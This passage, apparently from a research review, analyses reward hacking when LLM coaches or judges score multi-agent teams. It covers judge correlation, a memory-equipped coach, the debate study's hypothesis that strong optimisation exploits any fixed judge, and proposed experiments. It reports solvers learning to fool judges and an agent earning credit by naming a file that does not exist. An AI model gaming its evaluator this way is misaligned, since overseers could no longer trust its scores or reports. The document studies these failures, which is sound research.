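$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging the scores of three coaches reduces the typical error by 42% if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the reduction is only 11%, and adding more coaches can't raise it above 16%.

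In Soumik's measurements of judges' preferences, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o have an average preference of +0.08 for longer answers and +0.51 for markdown. A panel of the three would largely cancel Gemini's preference for length but would still reward agents for adding headings and bold type.

Asking the same coach repeatedly is even less useful against exploitation. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight votes from their judge for every solution, and the solver still learned to fool it. Taking the lowest score from several different coaches would be stricter than averaging, because an exploit would have to work on all of them. However, the harshest coach would decide most scores, and what it marks down would shape the agents as much as what another coach rewards.

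*Agent-as-a-Coach*, a 2026 workshop paper on improving MAPPA's coach, gives a single coach a memory. The coach can look up its earlier scores, track running averages, write notes to itself and reason over several turns before it scores an action. If it finds that it has been scoring regression work higher than classification work, it can adjust its scoring.

In preliminary runs with the three-agent data-science team, performance on one of the two kinds of task rose as performance on the other fell. The abstract calls this "adaptive rebalancing" and argues that a coach without memory could not have produced it. It gives no success rates, so readers cannot tell whether the team improved overall.

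Swings like these are what one would expect from a correction that arrives late. Let $x_t$ be the gap between regression and classification success at check $t$, and suppose the coach responds to the previous check with strength $k$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_{t-1}$$

If the gap is 20 points at two successive checks and $k$ is 0.5, the next gaps are 10, 0, −5, −5, −2.5 and 0, so the swings die out and the coach has corrected the imbalance. If $k$ is 1, the next gaps are 0, −20, −20, 0, 20 and 20, and the swings never end. If $k$ is above 1, the swings grow. If $k$ is 0.25 or below, the gap closes without swinging.

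The swings count as a correction if they shrink and average success over both kinds of task holds steady or rises. If they persist, the coach has replaced a steady imbalance with an alternating one, and the best checkpoint depends on when training stops. Such swings can also occur with a coach that has no memory, because when the same weights serve both kinds of task, learning one can temporarily damage the other even under constant rewards.

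A coach with memory may also correct scores that were already accurate, since a higher average for regression may reflect better regression work. Even if the higher average comes from a flat bonus, that bonus has no average effect on what an agent does within a given task. Equalising the averages could therefore make the scores less accurate without changing the agents' incentives within each task.

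Li and colleagues' other ideas for an active coach look more promising, because they give the coach new evidence. It could run an agent's code or open the files the agent reports saving. A Data Engineer agent then couldn't get a good score by printing the name of a file that doesn't exist. Li and colleagues also suggest that the coach could reward finished runs early in training and quality later, which would require it to know the team's success rate.

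Developers might also retrain the coach as the agents change. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a method that trains the policy and the reward model together so that the policy does not face a fixed target. But Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other often develop the same blind spots. Retraining the coach against fresh ground truth would reduce that risk, but this again requires labels.

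### Whether a better coach is enough

In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues offer a hypothesis that would rule out a better coach as a complete solution. They expect strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", to find and exploit its flaws unless something in the training process prevents it. The hypothesis depends on four premises:

1. Every fixed judge gives some bad outputs higher scores than honest work earns.
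2. Training will eventually lead the policy to produce such outputs.
3. At some point, exploiting the judge becomes an easier way to earn reward than doing the task better.
4. The judge does not change, so an exploit that works once keeps working.

Every judge almost certainly makes mistakes, but a mistake is worth exploiting only if it lets the policy score higher than it could with honest work. If the policy can already get 10 out of 10 with excellent work, an exploit can at best match that score. Exploits that score higher than honest work are therefore more plausible on hard tasks, where honest work often scores poorly, and with judges that lack the correct answer.

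Whether the policy finds the flaw depends on how often it produces the right kind of output by chance. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, this happened too rarely for exploitation to begin within 300 updates. The hypothesis refers to "strong" optimisation, so this result doesn't contradict it. But unless the hypothesis specifies a number of updates, it can't be refuted, because one can always say that a run was too short.

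In another experiment from the debate study, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers but still rewarded it for convincing the judge that it was right. The solver learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as a solver with ordinary instructions. The researchers suspect that solving the problem was the easiest way to win at that stage. With the handicapped judge and no critic, the solver spent about the first fifth of training learning to ignore the instruction before learning to hack. This suggests that a solver can improve honestly at first and then turn to exploitation once further honest gains become harder.

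A frozen coach such as MAPPA's satisfies the last premise by design, because it is a fixed source of reward. If developers audit the work and revise the coach's instructions, that source is fixed only between revisions.

Kenton and colleagues report that a single policy learned to hack the judge in every setup they tried. Each setup used the same small judge, with or without its reasoning, to score a stronger model on mathematics. These results support the hypothesis for weak judges but can't establish it for judges of any intelligence.

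Li and colleagues are more optimistic about coaches. They argue that a coach has two advantages over the agents, because it sees the results of an action before judging it and because criticising an action afterwards is easier than choosing one under uncertainty. They therefore expect even weak coaches to give feedback that steers agents toward better actions. In their view, a stronger coach mainly makes the scores less noisy, so training needs fewer attempts.

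Judging is clearly easier than acting when the question is whether a file exists, but less clearly so in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues point out that a judge who finds a flaw in a solution may still have to solve the problem itself, because a flawed argument can end in the right answer. They also used true answers to train critics on a fixed set of solutions. One critic learned to classify solutions accurately, but another, rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, improved only slowly. A stronger model's ability to judge was of limited use when a weaker model gave the verdict.

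The two views differ on what kind of errors a coach makes. Random errors average out, so more training is harmless, but if the coach consistently overrates certain actions, more training makes those actions more common. The table shows what each view predicts.

| Change | If errors are mainly noise | If errors are exploitable |
|---|---|---|
| Train for much longer | Success levels off | Success peaks and then falls |
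| Use a stronger coach | Same success in fewer updates | Higher peak and later fall |
| Average repeated scores from one coach | Faster, steadier learning | Success still falls |
| Track the coach's agreement with the truth | Steady | Declines |

The debate study's results match the right-hand column on long training, repeated scores and agreement with the truth. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, larger reward models allowed more useful training before quality fell, which also fits that column. Li and colleagues blame the decline in their data-science run on a consistent preference for regression, which is not noise. Their view could still be right for short runs with a coach much stronger than the agents, which the debate study did not test.

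Researchers could settle much of this by training identical mathematics teams with a weak, a medium and a strong coach for at least 1,000 updates, repeating each run several times, and testing checkpoints on about 400 labelled problems. If the noise view is right, all three teams should reach about the same final success rate, and those with stronger coaches should reach it sooner. If Kenton and colleagues are right, every team should eventually decline, with the strong coach's team declining last. A team that did not decline during the experiment would not refute them, since it might still find a flaw with longer training, but developers would know how long they could safely train with that coach.
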